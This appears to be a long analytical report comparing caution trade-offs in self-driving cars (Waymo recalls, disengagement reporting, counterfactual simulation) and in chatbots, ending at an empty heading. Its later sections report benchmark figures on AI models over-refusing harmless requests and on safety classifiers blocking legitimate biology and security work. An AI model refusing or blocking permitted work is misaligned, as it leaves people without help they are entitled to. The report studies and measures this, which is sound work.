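A recall over flooded roads looks more like the result of a badly chosen operating point. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2026), filed in May, Waymo says that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. The car detects the danger but responds too weakly, as Uber's did in Tempe. Waymo may have wanted to avoid rear-end collisions, but it doesn't give that reason. According to NHTSA, Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on where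 the cars could operate and to update their maps. Like the freeway ban, tighter limits prevent the dangerous error by ruling out trips, most of which would have been fine.

Hogan offers a different explanation for the traffic break and the hand-directed junctions. He argues that driving is partly a social activity, in which people wave each other on, read faces and improvise when the usual rules stop applying. A car that handles these exchanges badly will sometimes be too cautious, waiting for a driver who has already waved it through, and sometimes too assertive, pushing past a police officer who is asking it to stay back. A car that understood these exchanges better would make fewer errors of both kinds.

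### Fleet growth and crash rates

Waymo would have attracted more reports of bad driving even if its cars had kept driving the same way, because its fleet grew. A recall in May 2025, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered 1,212 vehicles with software from before November 2024. The school-bus recall, a year after that cutoff, covered 3,067, and the recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488. The filings define the affected vehicles differently, so they measure the fleet only roughly, but they suggest that it grew to about two and a half times its size in the first year and by nearly half in the second. With no change in driving, that growth would have produced between three and four times as many incidents at the end as at the start.

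Growth can't fully explain these incidents. Waymo noticed an increased rate of school-bus violations in autumn 2025 and traced it to a particular software release, although the return of school buses after the summer would also have raised the count. The 13 freeway incursions in April and May occurred on only three dates. Cars that share software and routes tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the seven incursions on 18 May more likely reflect one serious fault than seven separate ones.

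The company's usual defence is its crash record. In late 2025, it reported 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers have, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives its figure for all injury crashes as 80% fewer. By November 2026, Potter reports, Waymo was claiming reductions of 95% and 82%. The company counts crashes over the miles its cars drive with no human at the wheel and compares the rate with a benchmark for human drivers:

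reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crash rate / human crash rate).

The result depends on Waymo's estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same roads. This is hard to estimate because people leave many minor crashes unreported, and crash rates differ between cities and between freeways and side streets. Waymo's advantage would remain even if the estimate were considerably too high. If it were 50% too high, a true reduction of 73% in injury crashes would appear as 82%. The figure for serious crashes is less stable because such crashes are rare. Over a distance in which humans would have had 20, the difference between a 91% reduction and a 95% reduction is about one crash.

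The figures give no sign that assertive driving made Waymo's cars crash more. Injury crashes fell from 20% of the human rate to 18% during the year in which people complained most about how the cars drove. If both figures include all the miles since the service began, the recent rate is below 18%, because the older miles raise the average. But Waymo also improved other parts of its software and expanded to new cities in the same period. The crash rates therefore can't rule out that Waymo gave up some of the safety gain to drive more assertively, like the company that fitted better sensors in the first section.

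Crash rates also leave out most of the violations described here. The cars that passed school buses under the faulty release hit nobody, so they didn't affect the crash rate, although each pass was safe only if no child was in the way. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. One collision is weak evidence about a crash rate, and neither agency has linked it to assertive driving.

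Comparing Waymo's violations with those of human drivers would be useful, and human drivers did badly on East Oltorf Street. Waymo says its updated cars do better than people around school buses, but it has not published the two violation rates. Koopman and Widen's objection to automating a breach of the law would still stand even if the comparison favoured Waymo.

The before-and-after counts that would show whether Waymo traded overcaution for overassertiveness are missing. For overcaution, they would include how often a car stopped needlessly, how long it blocked others and how often it asked for help. For overassertiveness, they would include violations per school bus, construction zone or dark signal encountered, since totals rise with the fleet. The answers from remote assistance need a separate error rate. Waymo could work out much of this from its own records, because it owns all the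 cars and told NHTSA that it knows which software each one runs.

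## California's disengagement reports as a measure of caution

Waymo publishes no such counts, but from 2014 until April 2026 California required every company testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report a related number, its disengagements. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control during a test drive. Journalists and campaigners compared companies by miles driven per disengagement. This figure doesn't show whether a car was too timid or too assertive, only how often an operator took over, usually because something had gone wrong. A company can also change the figure without changing the car, so it is a worse measure of how well a car drives than it appears to be.

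### What companies had to count

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies to report a disengagement if the technology failed or if the operator had to take control immediately for safety. For each disengagement, the company had to give the type of road, who or what initiated it, and the cause in plain language. It also had to report each car's monthly mileage.

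The DMV adopted this narrow definition so that companies would not report each "common or routine disengagement", according to Driverless' *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*. Companies did not have to report an operator switching to manual at the end of a shift. On a strict reading, they also did not have to report an operator taking over out of impatience when the car waited behind a parked truck, unless the wait was dangerous. The definition therefore tended to exclude disengagements caused by overcaution.

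Companies interpreted the reporting rule differently. *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* argues that the annual figures were not very useful because teams differed too much in what they counted as a disengagement. Even the DMV later described the old rule more broadly than its text, as covering any deactivation, including routine ones.

The stated causes of disengagements rarely show whether the car was too cautious or too assertive. Waymo attributed most of its disengagements in 2016 to "software glitches", according to a news report reproduced by techyes. It attributed dozens more to "unwanted maneuvers", "perception discrepancies" and reckless behaviour by other road users. An unwanted manoeuvre could be a needless hard stop or a lurch into the next lane, and a perception discrepancy could mean that the car detected an obstacle that wasn't there or missed a real one.

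### The last annual figures

Companies drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). That was about twice the 4.5 million in the agency's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog calculated disengagement rates for three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

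| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro, which supplies driving technology for Uber's planned robotaxis, had averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement the year before. Consumer Watchdog treats the drop as a sign that the technology is unproven. That may be right, but Nuro's rate would also have dropped if it had moved to harder streets or told its operators to step in sooner. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* quotes Waymo as saying that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology.

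Waymo's history supports the complaint. In 2016 it reported one disengagement per 5,000 miles, four times better than the year before. Driverless calculated that three more years at that pace would bring the figure to one per 330,000 miles, but called the forecast highly speculative. Nine years later the actual figure was one per 19,234 miles, even though Waymo had by then removed the human driver from its taxi service. The reports exclude that service because companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit. They also exclude simulations, tests in other states and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's.

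### Two fleets with the same rate

Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 test miles and report every takeover. At the first, operators mostly take over because the company's timid cars are stuck or needlessly slow, while at the second they mostly take over because its assertive cars are about to do something dangerous. Suppose also that one in ten of the dangerous situations would have ended in a collision without the takeover.

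| Fleet | Takeovers for timidity | Takeovers for danger | Miles per takeover | Collisions expected without operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 45 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Assertive | 5 | 45 | 2,000 | 4.5 |
| Timid fleet made bolder | 25 | 10 | 2,857 | 1.0 |
| Assertive fleet made more cautious | 25 | 30 | 1,818 | 3.0 |

The first two fleets have the same disengagement rate, but without operators the assertive one would have nine times as many collisions. The rate can also move in the wrong direction. When the timid company makes its cars more assertive, its rate improves by 43% but expected collisions double. If the assertive company makes its cars more cautious, its rate gets worse even though expected collisions fall by a third.

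People take over from conservative automated cars as well as aggressive ones. In *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), volunteers rode in a driving simulator whose automated mode followed the car ahead either conservatively or aggressively. In 48 automated drives, they took over 19 times from the conservative style and 15 times from the aggressive one. They could lose part of a cash bonus if they arrived late, which probably made them less patient with the conservative style.

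In the model that Zhong and colleagues fitted to these takeovers, a driver builds up distrust as the car's speed and following distance differ from what the driver would choose, and takes over when the distrust reaches a threshold. The model squares those differences, so following ten metres too close adds as much distrust as hanging ten metres too far back. A takeover in this model shows that the car and the person disagree, but not which of them is more cautious. (A separate term for running late does have a direction.)

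The number of disengagements also depends on which roads a company chooses. If operators take over once per 1,000 miles in the city and once per 20,000 on freeways, a company that splits 100,000 miles equally between the two will have about 52 takeovers. If it drives nine-tenths of those miles on freeways, the same car will have about 14. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*, said that a company wanting to look better could drive easy freeway miles in California and do its real testing elsewhere.

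### Telling operators to wait

A company can also improve its rate by having operators step in later. Suppose the assertive fleet's operators wait one second longer, and 30 of the 45 dangerous situations resolve in that time. Reported takeovers then fall from 50 to 20. In the remaining 15 dangerous situations, the operator has one second less to prevent a collision, and a car at 40 mph travels 18 metres in that second.

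Taking over doesn't remove the danger immediately. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 cases in which ordinary drivers took over from driver assistance while closing on the vehicle ahead. They measured time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to meet at their current speeds. In 78.5% of the cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. An operator who waits to take over therefore has less time to avoid a collision, and that time will probably keep shrinking after the takeover.

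Some companies do ask operators to wait. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 test-car operators from eight companies in China. Companies that prioritized efficient testing and good data tended to ask for fewer takeovers, because an operator who steps in immediately doesn't find out what the car would have done. Companies that prioritized safety told operators to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. Operators mostly followed these instructions when the risk was low, but said they ignored them in emergencies.

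Tesla has used a similar practice. The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* describes a "critical intervention" team whose members let the software drive and stepped in only to prevent a collision. California did not require disengagement reports for Tesla's driver assistance, so improving a published rate can't have been the reason. The Chinese companies also wanted better data. These accounts show that companies do change when they have operators step in, but they are not evidence that any company did so to improve a California figure. Uber's Arizona team had a motive closer to that one, since it hoped to give its chief executive a ride without human intervention.

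Operators can also intervene when they don't need to. Walker Smith told Anand that Uber's 2017 figures suggested its operators regularly took over out of caution when no accident was imminent. That is sensible during a test, since a needless takeover does little harm and a missed one could kill somebody. But a company that encourages it will have a worse disengagement rate than one that doesn't.

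### Simulating what the car would have done

Counterfactual simulation makes better use of a takeover by estimating what would have happened without it. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied it to Waymo's cars around Phoenix. They started from the car's position, speed and sensor data at the moment of the takeover and simulated the next few seconds with the software version the car had been using. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of anyone nearby.

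An overlap between the simulated Waymo and another road user's recorded path doesn't prove that they would have collided, because the other person might have reacted. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian on the sidewalk, but the operator saw that the pedestrian wasn't crossing and kept going. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so the recorded path of that driver's car runs through the slower simulated Waymo. In such cases, Waymo replaced the recorded path with one generated by a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. If the simulation still ended in a collision, Waymo estimated its severity from the speed and angle of impact.

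The study covers 6.1 million miles with operators in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. It counts 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated, none of them likely to cause severe injury. The cars actually touched something 20 times, but two of those would have been worse without the operator, so Waymo counted their simulated versions instead.

More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Since 27 takeovers prevented a contact altogether, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles on average. Waymo counted every deactivation, including routine ones, which shows how much a disengagement rate depends on what counts as a disengagement.

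The operators' interventions mattered most in the more serious cases. Thirteen of the 29 simulated contacts carried at least a 10% chance of injury, compared with four of the 18 actual ones. Fourteen of the 15 collisions with crossing or turning vehicles happened only in simulation, because an operator had taken over. Fourteen of the 18 actual contacts were vehicles hitting the Waymo from behind, which an operator can do little to prevent.

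The same simulations could measure overcaution. In the example of the pedestrian on the sidewalk, they would show how much time the software would have wasted by slowing down. Waymo published only the contacts, so its study can't show how much needless delay the company accepted to keep contacts rare. A count of contacts also doesn't distinguish a car that would have missed a cyclist by a few centimetres from one that would have missed by three metres. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) has a separate category for near-crashes, in which simulated cars come within half a second of colliding.

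All these results depend on the model of the other road users. Waymo's model gives one fixed response to each situation, whereas a real driver's response varies and might be delayed by looking at a phone. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened on the road, and that some events simulated as harmless might have ended in collisions. The model is also proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the cases.

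Nobody can check a simulated outcome against reality, because each real drive has only one ending. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) instead runs an event in a simulator, then replays the same world with only the test car's movement changed. The replay provides a correct answer for judging a program's prediction. This test measures how well a program predicts a simulated world, but people on real roads may behave differently.

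Other recent work tries to identify what was wrong with the car's driving before a takeover. *DRARL* (2025) picks out the takeovers caused by bad driving decisions and retrains the car on those. It excludes takeovers that had no real reason or another cause, such as an obstacle the car failed to recognise. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, then applied it to the assisted driving beforehand to see whether the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a person would have allowed. Takeovers were more likely when this excess was larger, but including it improved predictions of takeovers only slightly. They set the excess to zero whenever the car braked more than a person would, so their measure can detect assertiveness but not overcaution.

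### How long rare harm takes to show

A fleet has to drive very far before a record without deaths proves much. The limit of about 3 in n, which applied to Tesla's rolling stops, also applies to miles driven without harm. If a harm occurs at a rate of r per mile, the probability of n clean miles is about e^(−rn), and the limit at 95% confidence is the rate that makes this probability 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

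Waymo's 6.1 million miles without a severe collision therefore show only that the true rate of such collisions was probably below one per two million miles. Schwall and colleagues say that this distance is too short to draw meaningful conclusions about severe harm.

Roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a death, or about 474 million with one. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, after years of service. A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without a death, so most such fleets would need to drive much farther. A RAND report quoted by Consumer Watchdog puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes billions.

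Detecting a change in the operating point is also slow. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles a day, stops needlessly once per 100 miles and seriously injures someone once per 10 million miles. The company then makes its cars more assertive. Needless stops halve from 1,000 a day to 500, a drop visible on the first day. Serious injuries double from one every 100 days to one every 50. Even if the company knew the old injury rate exactly, it would need about 90 million miles, or two and a half years, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase, and it would have changed the software many times by then.

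Companies therefore watch minor collisions, which are common enough to reveal a change sooner. But minor and fatal collisions have different causes. According to the crash statistics in Waymo's study, rear-end collisions make up 34% of all collisions on American urban roads with limits up to 45 mph, but only 5% of fatal ones. Collisions with pedestrians or cyclists make up 2% of the total but 33% of the fatal ones. If a software change cut rear-end collisions by a fifth and raised collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by a fifth, total collisions would fall by about 6% while fatal ones would rise by nearly 6%.

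### What replaced the reports

The DMV proposed new rules in April 2025 and revised them that December, after commenters asked it to collect data on system failures instead of disengagements (California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*). The final rules took effect on 28 April 2026 and ended disengagement reporting. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights". California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists what companies must send instead, with the first monthly reports due in August and the first quarterly reports in September.

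| What companies report | Which cars | What a high count may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisations | Driverless, in testing or public service | Overcaution or a breakdown |
| Police notices of traffic violations | All | Assertiveness or a failure to recognise a rule |
| Hard braking | Test cars | False alarms or late reactions to real danger |
| Takeovers after a system failure | Test cars with operators, and some cars sold to the public | Unreliable equipment or software |
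| Collisions and miles driven | All | Harm, and the distance needed to calculate rates |

This is a clear improvement. If a company makes its driverless cars bolder, immobilisations should fall and police notices should rise, so the two counts together can reveal a trade-off that the disengagement rate would have hidden. Both will miss a lot, since officers see few violations and a car that hesitates for a minute before moving off will probably not count as immobilised. Companies also no longer have to report when an operator takes over from a car that is working as designed but driving badly. This loses some information, but it lets companies tell operators to step in early without making their published figures worse.

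Hard braking is the measure most open to misreading. The definition proposed in February 2026 covers braking that exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second and reduces the car's speed by at least 3 m/s, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. Uber's one-second hold would have lowered this count by suppressing false alarms. Uber's car in Tempe would not have added to the count before hitting Elaine Herzberg, because its software planned only a gradual slowdown.

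## Chatbots that refuse too much, and what happened when refusals were cut

Overcaution is easier to measure in chatbots than in cars, because researchers can send the same thousand questions to 30 language models and repeat the test on next year's versions, but they can't put two fleets through identical traffic. For a chatbot, a false alarm is an over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request, and a miss is a harmful answer. Developers have cut refusals several times since 2023, and figures for both errors are available for some of these changes.

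### How safety training produces over-refusal

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it may continue a request for bomb instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then train it on example conversations, some of which pair a dangerous request with a refusal. Because these examples don't define danger, the model learns whatever features of a request predict a refusal, and single words are among the easiest. If "kill", "shoot" and "blow up" occur mostly in the dangerous examples, a model can do well in training by refusing whenever they appear. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 complaint that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

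Röttger and colleagues' *XSTest* (2023) tests whether chatbots refuse too much, using 250 harmless questions written by hand, including one about Harry Potter's criminal history. They concluded that models overreacted to certain words and phrases. One version of Meta's Llama 2 readily explained how to blow up a balloon, while another called the question "not meaningful" and didn't answer it. A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, changed how often models refused, but not consistently enough to guarantee safety without over-refusal.

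### What OR-Bench measured

By 2024, Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of those 250 questions properly, so Cui and colleagues automated writing harder ones. They had a lightly restricted model write 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and then rewrite each request as five milder ones. Three other models voted on whether the results were harmless, and 80,000 prompts passed. About 1,000 of these, which at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, became a hard subset. The team used a separate set of 600 toxic prompts to identify models that avoid over-refusal by answering everything.

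Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families and ranked them twice, by how many toxic prompts they refused and by how many harmless ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. They conclude that for most models, more safety comes with more over-refusal.

The correlation fits that conclusion, but it compares different models, so it doesn't show the trade-off within any one of them. It also uses only the models' rankings and ignores how far apart they are. A developer could cut a model's false refusals by 40 percentage points, let through one more harmful answer in a hundred, and leave the ranking almost unchanged. Models can also differ on only one of the two errors. The last GPT-3.5-turbo release and an early 2024 release of GPT-4 refused nearly the same share of the hard harmless prompts, 12.7% and 12.1%, but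 GPT-4 was much safer on the toxic ones.

Changing the instructions to a single model gives more direct evidence of a trade-off. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers, GPT-3.5-turbo refused around 35% more of the toxic prompts and around 55% more of the harmless ones. The same instruction produced a much better trade-off in Mistral Large, which refused around 20% more of the toxic prompts and only around 10% more of the harmless ones.

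Successive releases within a family moved in both directions.

| Family | Hard harmless prompts refused, earlier model | Later model | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 57.4% (March 2023) | 12.7% (January 2024) | Later model refused fewer, only 62% |
| Llama | 96.0% (Llama 2 70B) | 3.0% (Llama 3.1 70B) | Later models refused fewer |
| Gemini | 9.7% (1.0 Pro) | 88.0% (1.5 Pro) | Later models refused more |
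| Claude | 91.0% (3 Opus) | 43.8% (3.5 Sonnet) | Among the safest families tested |

OpenAI's cut to GPT-3.5-turbo's refusals is the clearest example of reducing needless refusals by accepting more answers to requests the model should refuse. Google, by contrast, made Gemini refuse more.

The percentages overstate how often these models refuse in ordinary use, because the hard subset consists of prompts that models had already refused. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset but 73% of the full 80,000. The selection can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two equally cautious models each refuse 10% of harmless prompts, independently of each other. On a test made only of prompts that the first model refused, the first will refuse 100% and the second about 10%. A new model whose refusals weren't used to select the prompts will therefore tend to look less cautious than the older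 models whose refusals were.

Some of the "harmless" prompts are probably harmful as well. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the rewritten prompts were toxic before the vote, 1.8% of those that passed would still be toxic. That would be about 1,450 of the 80,000, more than the entire hard subset. They put the starting share below a tenth, which would make the number smaller. But models are right to refuse toxic prompts, so these will collect in the hard subset unless a further check removes them.

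### Biology prompts and Youden's J

The spread in over-refusal between current models is strong evidence that a given level of safety doesn't require a fixed amount of it. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed mainly in the target. The benign version targeted an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. A separate control set contained 15 openly harmful requests that any well-trained model should refuse.

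Nine models on the public leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, refused at least 95% of the control requests. Their refusal rates on the benign tasks ran from 3% for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 91% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. (A partly different panel of judging models assessed one of the nine, Claude Opus 4.8, but its 57% doesn't affect the range.)

Weidener and colleagues summarise both errors with Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Grok refused all of the control requests and 3.0% of the benign ones, so

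J = 1.000 − 0.030 = 0.970.

A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, as does one that refuses nothing or refuses at random.

| Model | Benign tasks refused | Dual-use tasks refused | Control requests refused | J, dual-use | J, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
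| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |

The last two columns differ because J depends on which requests count as dangerous. The paper mainly uses the dual-use tasks, and the leaderboard uses the control requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks excellent when J is based on the control requests and poor when it is based on the dual-use tasks. The control requests are the safer standard because the dual-use tasks still have a legitimate research purpose. A protein that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote, so refusing such a task isn't clearly correct.

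J describes one operating point, so it can change when the threshold moves. The car in the first section had a J of 0.935 − 0.166 = 0.769 with its threshold at 1%. Raising the threshold to 2.9% increased J to 0.865 − 0.080 = 0.785, although the sensors stayed the same and collisions doubled.

J also gives a percentage point of misses the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, this treats a harmful answer as 999 times as bad as a needless refusal. That ratio may be too high for a rude joke and is far too low for help with a biological weapon. The weighting also affects which model ranks first. On the dual-use tasks, Grok has the higher J, but Claude Opus 4.5 missed none of them while Grok missed 18.3%, so Opus 4.5 ranks higher once a point of misses counts for more than about 1.6 points of false alarms.

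No weighting of these two sets of tasks favours Anthropic's Opus 4.7 over Opus 4.5, because Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign tasks and Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use task. Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression. However, the test couldn't have shown an improvement on requests that Opus 4.5 already refused, and it doesn't measure how well either model resists people who disguise a harmful aim. Opus 4.8 later refused fewer of the benign tasks, 57%.

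Some of these refusals may come from a separate filter with a few standard replies, not from the models. The judges' labels suggest this, because they gave the same reason, safety policy, for 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals. Refusal rates also varied greatly by task. For harmless human proteins, the four Anthropic models in the paper refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme.

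### Anthropic's changes from 2024 to 2026

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said the new models refused fewer harmless requests. Cui and colleagues found only a small improvement. Claude 2.1 had refused 99.8% of the prompts in their hard subset, and the three Claude 3 models refused between 91.0% and 96.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 43.8%. Part of that drop may reflect how the team chose the prompts, since it was building the test around the time this model came out, but Anthropic's own report also showed a large improvement. Claude remained one of the model families that refused toxic prompts most often, so cutting refusals doesn't seem to have caused a surge in harmful answers, though a smaller rise is possible.

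Anthropic's later system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, include two error rates from the company's own tests: harmful responses to requests that break its rules, and refusals of benign requests. Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of rule-breaking requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Opus 4.5 reached 99.78%, but it refused 0.23% of benign requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1. If the tests are comparable, harmful responses fell from 1.24% to 0.22% between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, while refusals of benign requests rose by 0.1 percentage points.

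That tradeoff is less favorable than it looks because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless requests on these subjects for every harmful one. Out of 10,000 harmful requests and ten million harmless ones, Opus 4.5 would give 102 fewer harmful answers and 10,000 more needless refusals. That is about 98 needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Many people would still accept this for requests about chemical weapons, but perhaps not for mild insults.

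Opus 4.5's over-refusal rate of 0.23% on Anthropic's test is also about 140 times lower than its 32.9% on the benign tasks in RefusalBench. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic's test covers a broad range of sensitive subjects, while RefusalBench covers protein design, where the company is especially wary. An over-refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the requests used to measure it.

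In 2026, most of the complaints were about classifiers, separate programs that screen a conversation for dangerous content. Anthropic reported that the model behind Claude Fable 5 very rarely over-refused on subjects covered by the company's usage policy. Outside testers, who used the model with the classifiers running, got frequent refusals. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions, and the evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of the tasks.

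A strict classifier can cancel out a well-adjusted model. If the model refuses 0.1% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks 5% of the rest, the combined rate is

1 − 0.999 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%.

Halving the model's own rate would lower this total by only about 0.05 points, so the classifier is the part to improve. Anthropic softened the effect of a block by passing the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This makes a false alarm less harmful, which justifies a more cautious threshold under the formula in the first section. The fallback helps less when the user needs the stronger model or when the switch happens halfway through a long task.

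Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. It continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Whether this improved the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers depends on which requests it released. Suppose the classifier had blocked 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and now blocks only 1,500 of them. If all ten are still blocked, Anthropic has removed 8,500 false alarms without letting through any more dangerous requests. If it reduced blocks evenly, eight or nine of the ten now get through. Keeping the blocks on the riskiest subjects made the first outcome more likely, but we can't confirm it from the fall in blocks alone.

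Anthropic has varied its safety margins by type of danger. For Fable 5.1, it chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model is more capable there, and accepted that the classifiers would block some benign uses. These classifiers still produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, another of its 2026 models, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tests in the company's coding tool, but also over-refused more. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, also from 2026, responded harmlessly to harmful requests at a high rate and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also noted that Opus 5 sometimes gave too much detail in longer conversations.

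### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models to answer in full if the user's purpose seemed harmless and to refuse if it seemed malicious. Neither response suits many questions about biology or computer security, because a general explanation would help a student and harm nobody, while a detailed procedure could help an attacker. A model that can only answer in full or refuse will either give out the detailed procedure or withhold the harmless explanation.

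Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, which judges the answer instead. First, the model studies examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then practises on further requests, and graders give each of its answers a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

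r = h × s.

A refusal can score some points for helpfulness if it gives a reason and points to something useful. The following example uses invented scores for an ambiguous biology question to show how the reward works.

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward h × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full laboratory procedure | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation without the dangerous steps | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

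A strict refuse-or-comply reward would favour the procedure or the refusal, depending on how the trainers had labelled the request, but never the general explanation. OpenAI also multiplies the scores, so a completely unsafe but helpful answer gets a reward of zero. If the scores were added, that answer would get 1.0, close to the flat refusal's 1.1.

Multiplying the two scores still allows a small loss of safety to be offset by greater helpfulness. An answer that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety earns 0.90, more than a perfectly safe answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness. How much this matters depends on how harshly the grader marks minor violations.

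To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They graded both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on benign and ambiguous requests. On malicious requests, they scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, largely because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal. The model was slightly less safe on one group, malicious requests about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild.

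OpenAI also changed its definition of a harmful answer. Under the old policy, models were supposed to refuse requests that came too close to seeking advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, an answer is harmful if it would make harm materially easier, so a broad overview of how thieves steal cars is now acceptable. Some old refusals therefore count as mistakes without any change in the model's ability to distinguish between requests. Human reviewers who hadn't seen the policy rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

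GPT-5 also beat the older o3 on safety and helpfulness, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the smaller experiment is better evidence for the method. However, that experiment measured helpfulness, not how often each version wrongly refused. GPT-5 still refuses too much in some areas. In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on harmless health questions and found that GPT-5 and other large models over-refused more than smaller ones. Models tuned for safety often refused up to 80% of the hardest questions.

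### ChatGPT's looser limits and GPT-6

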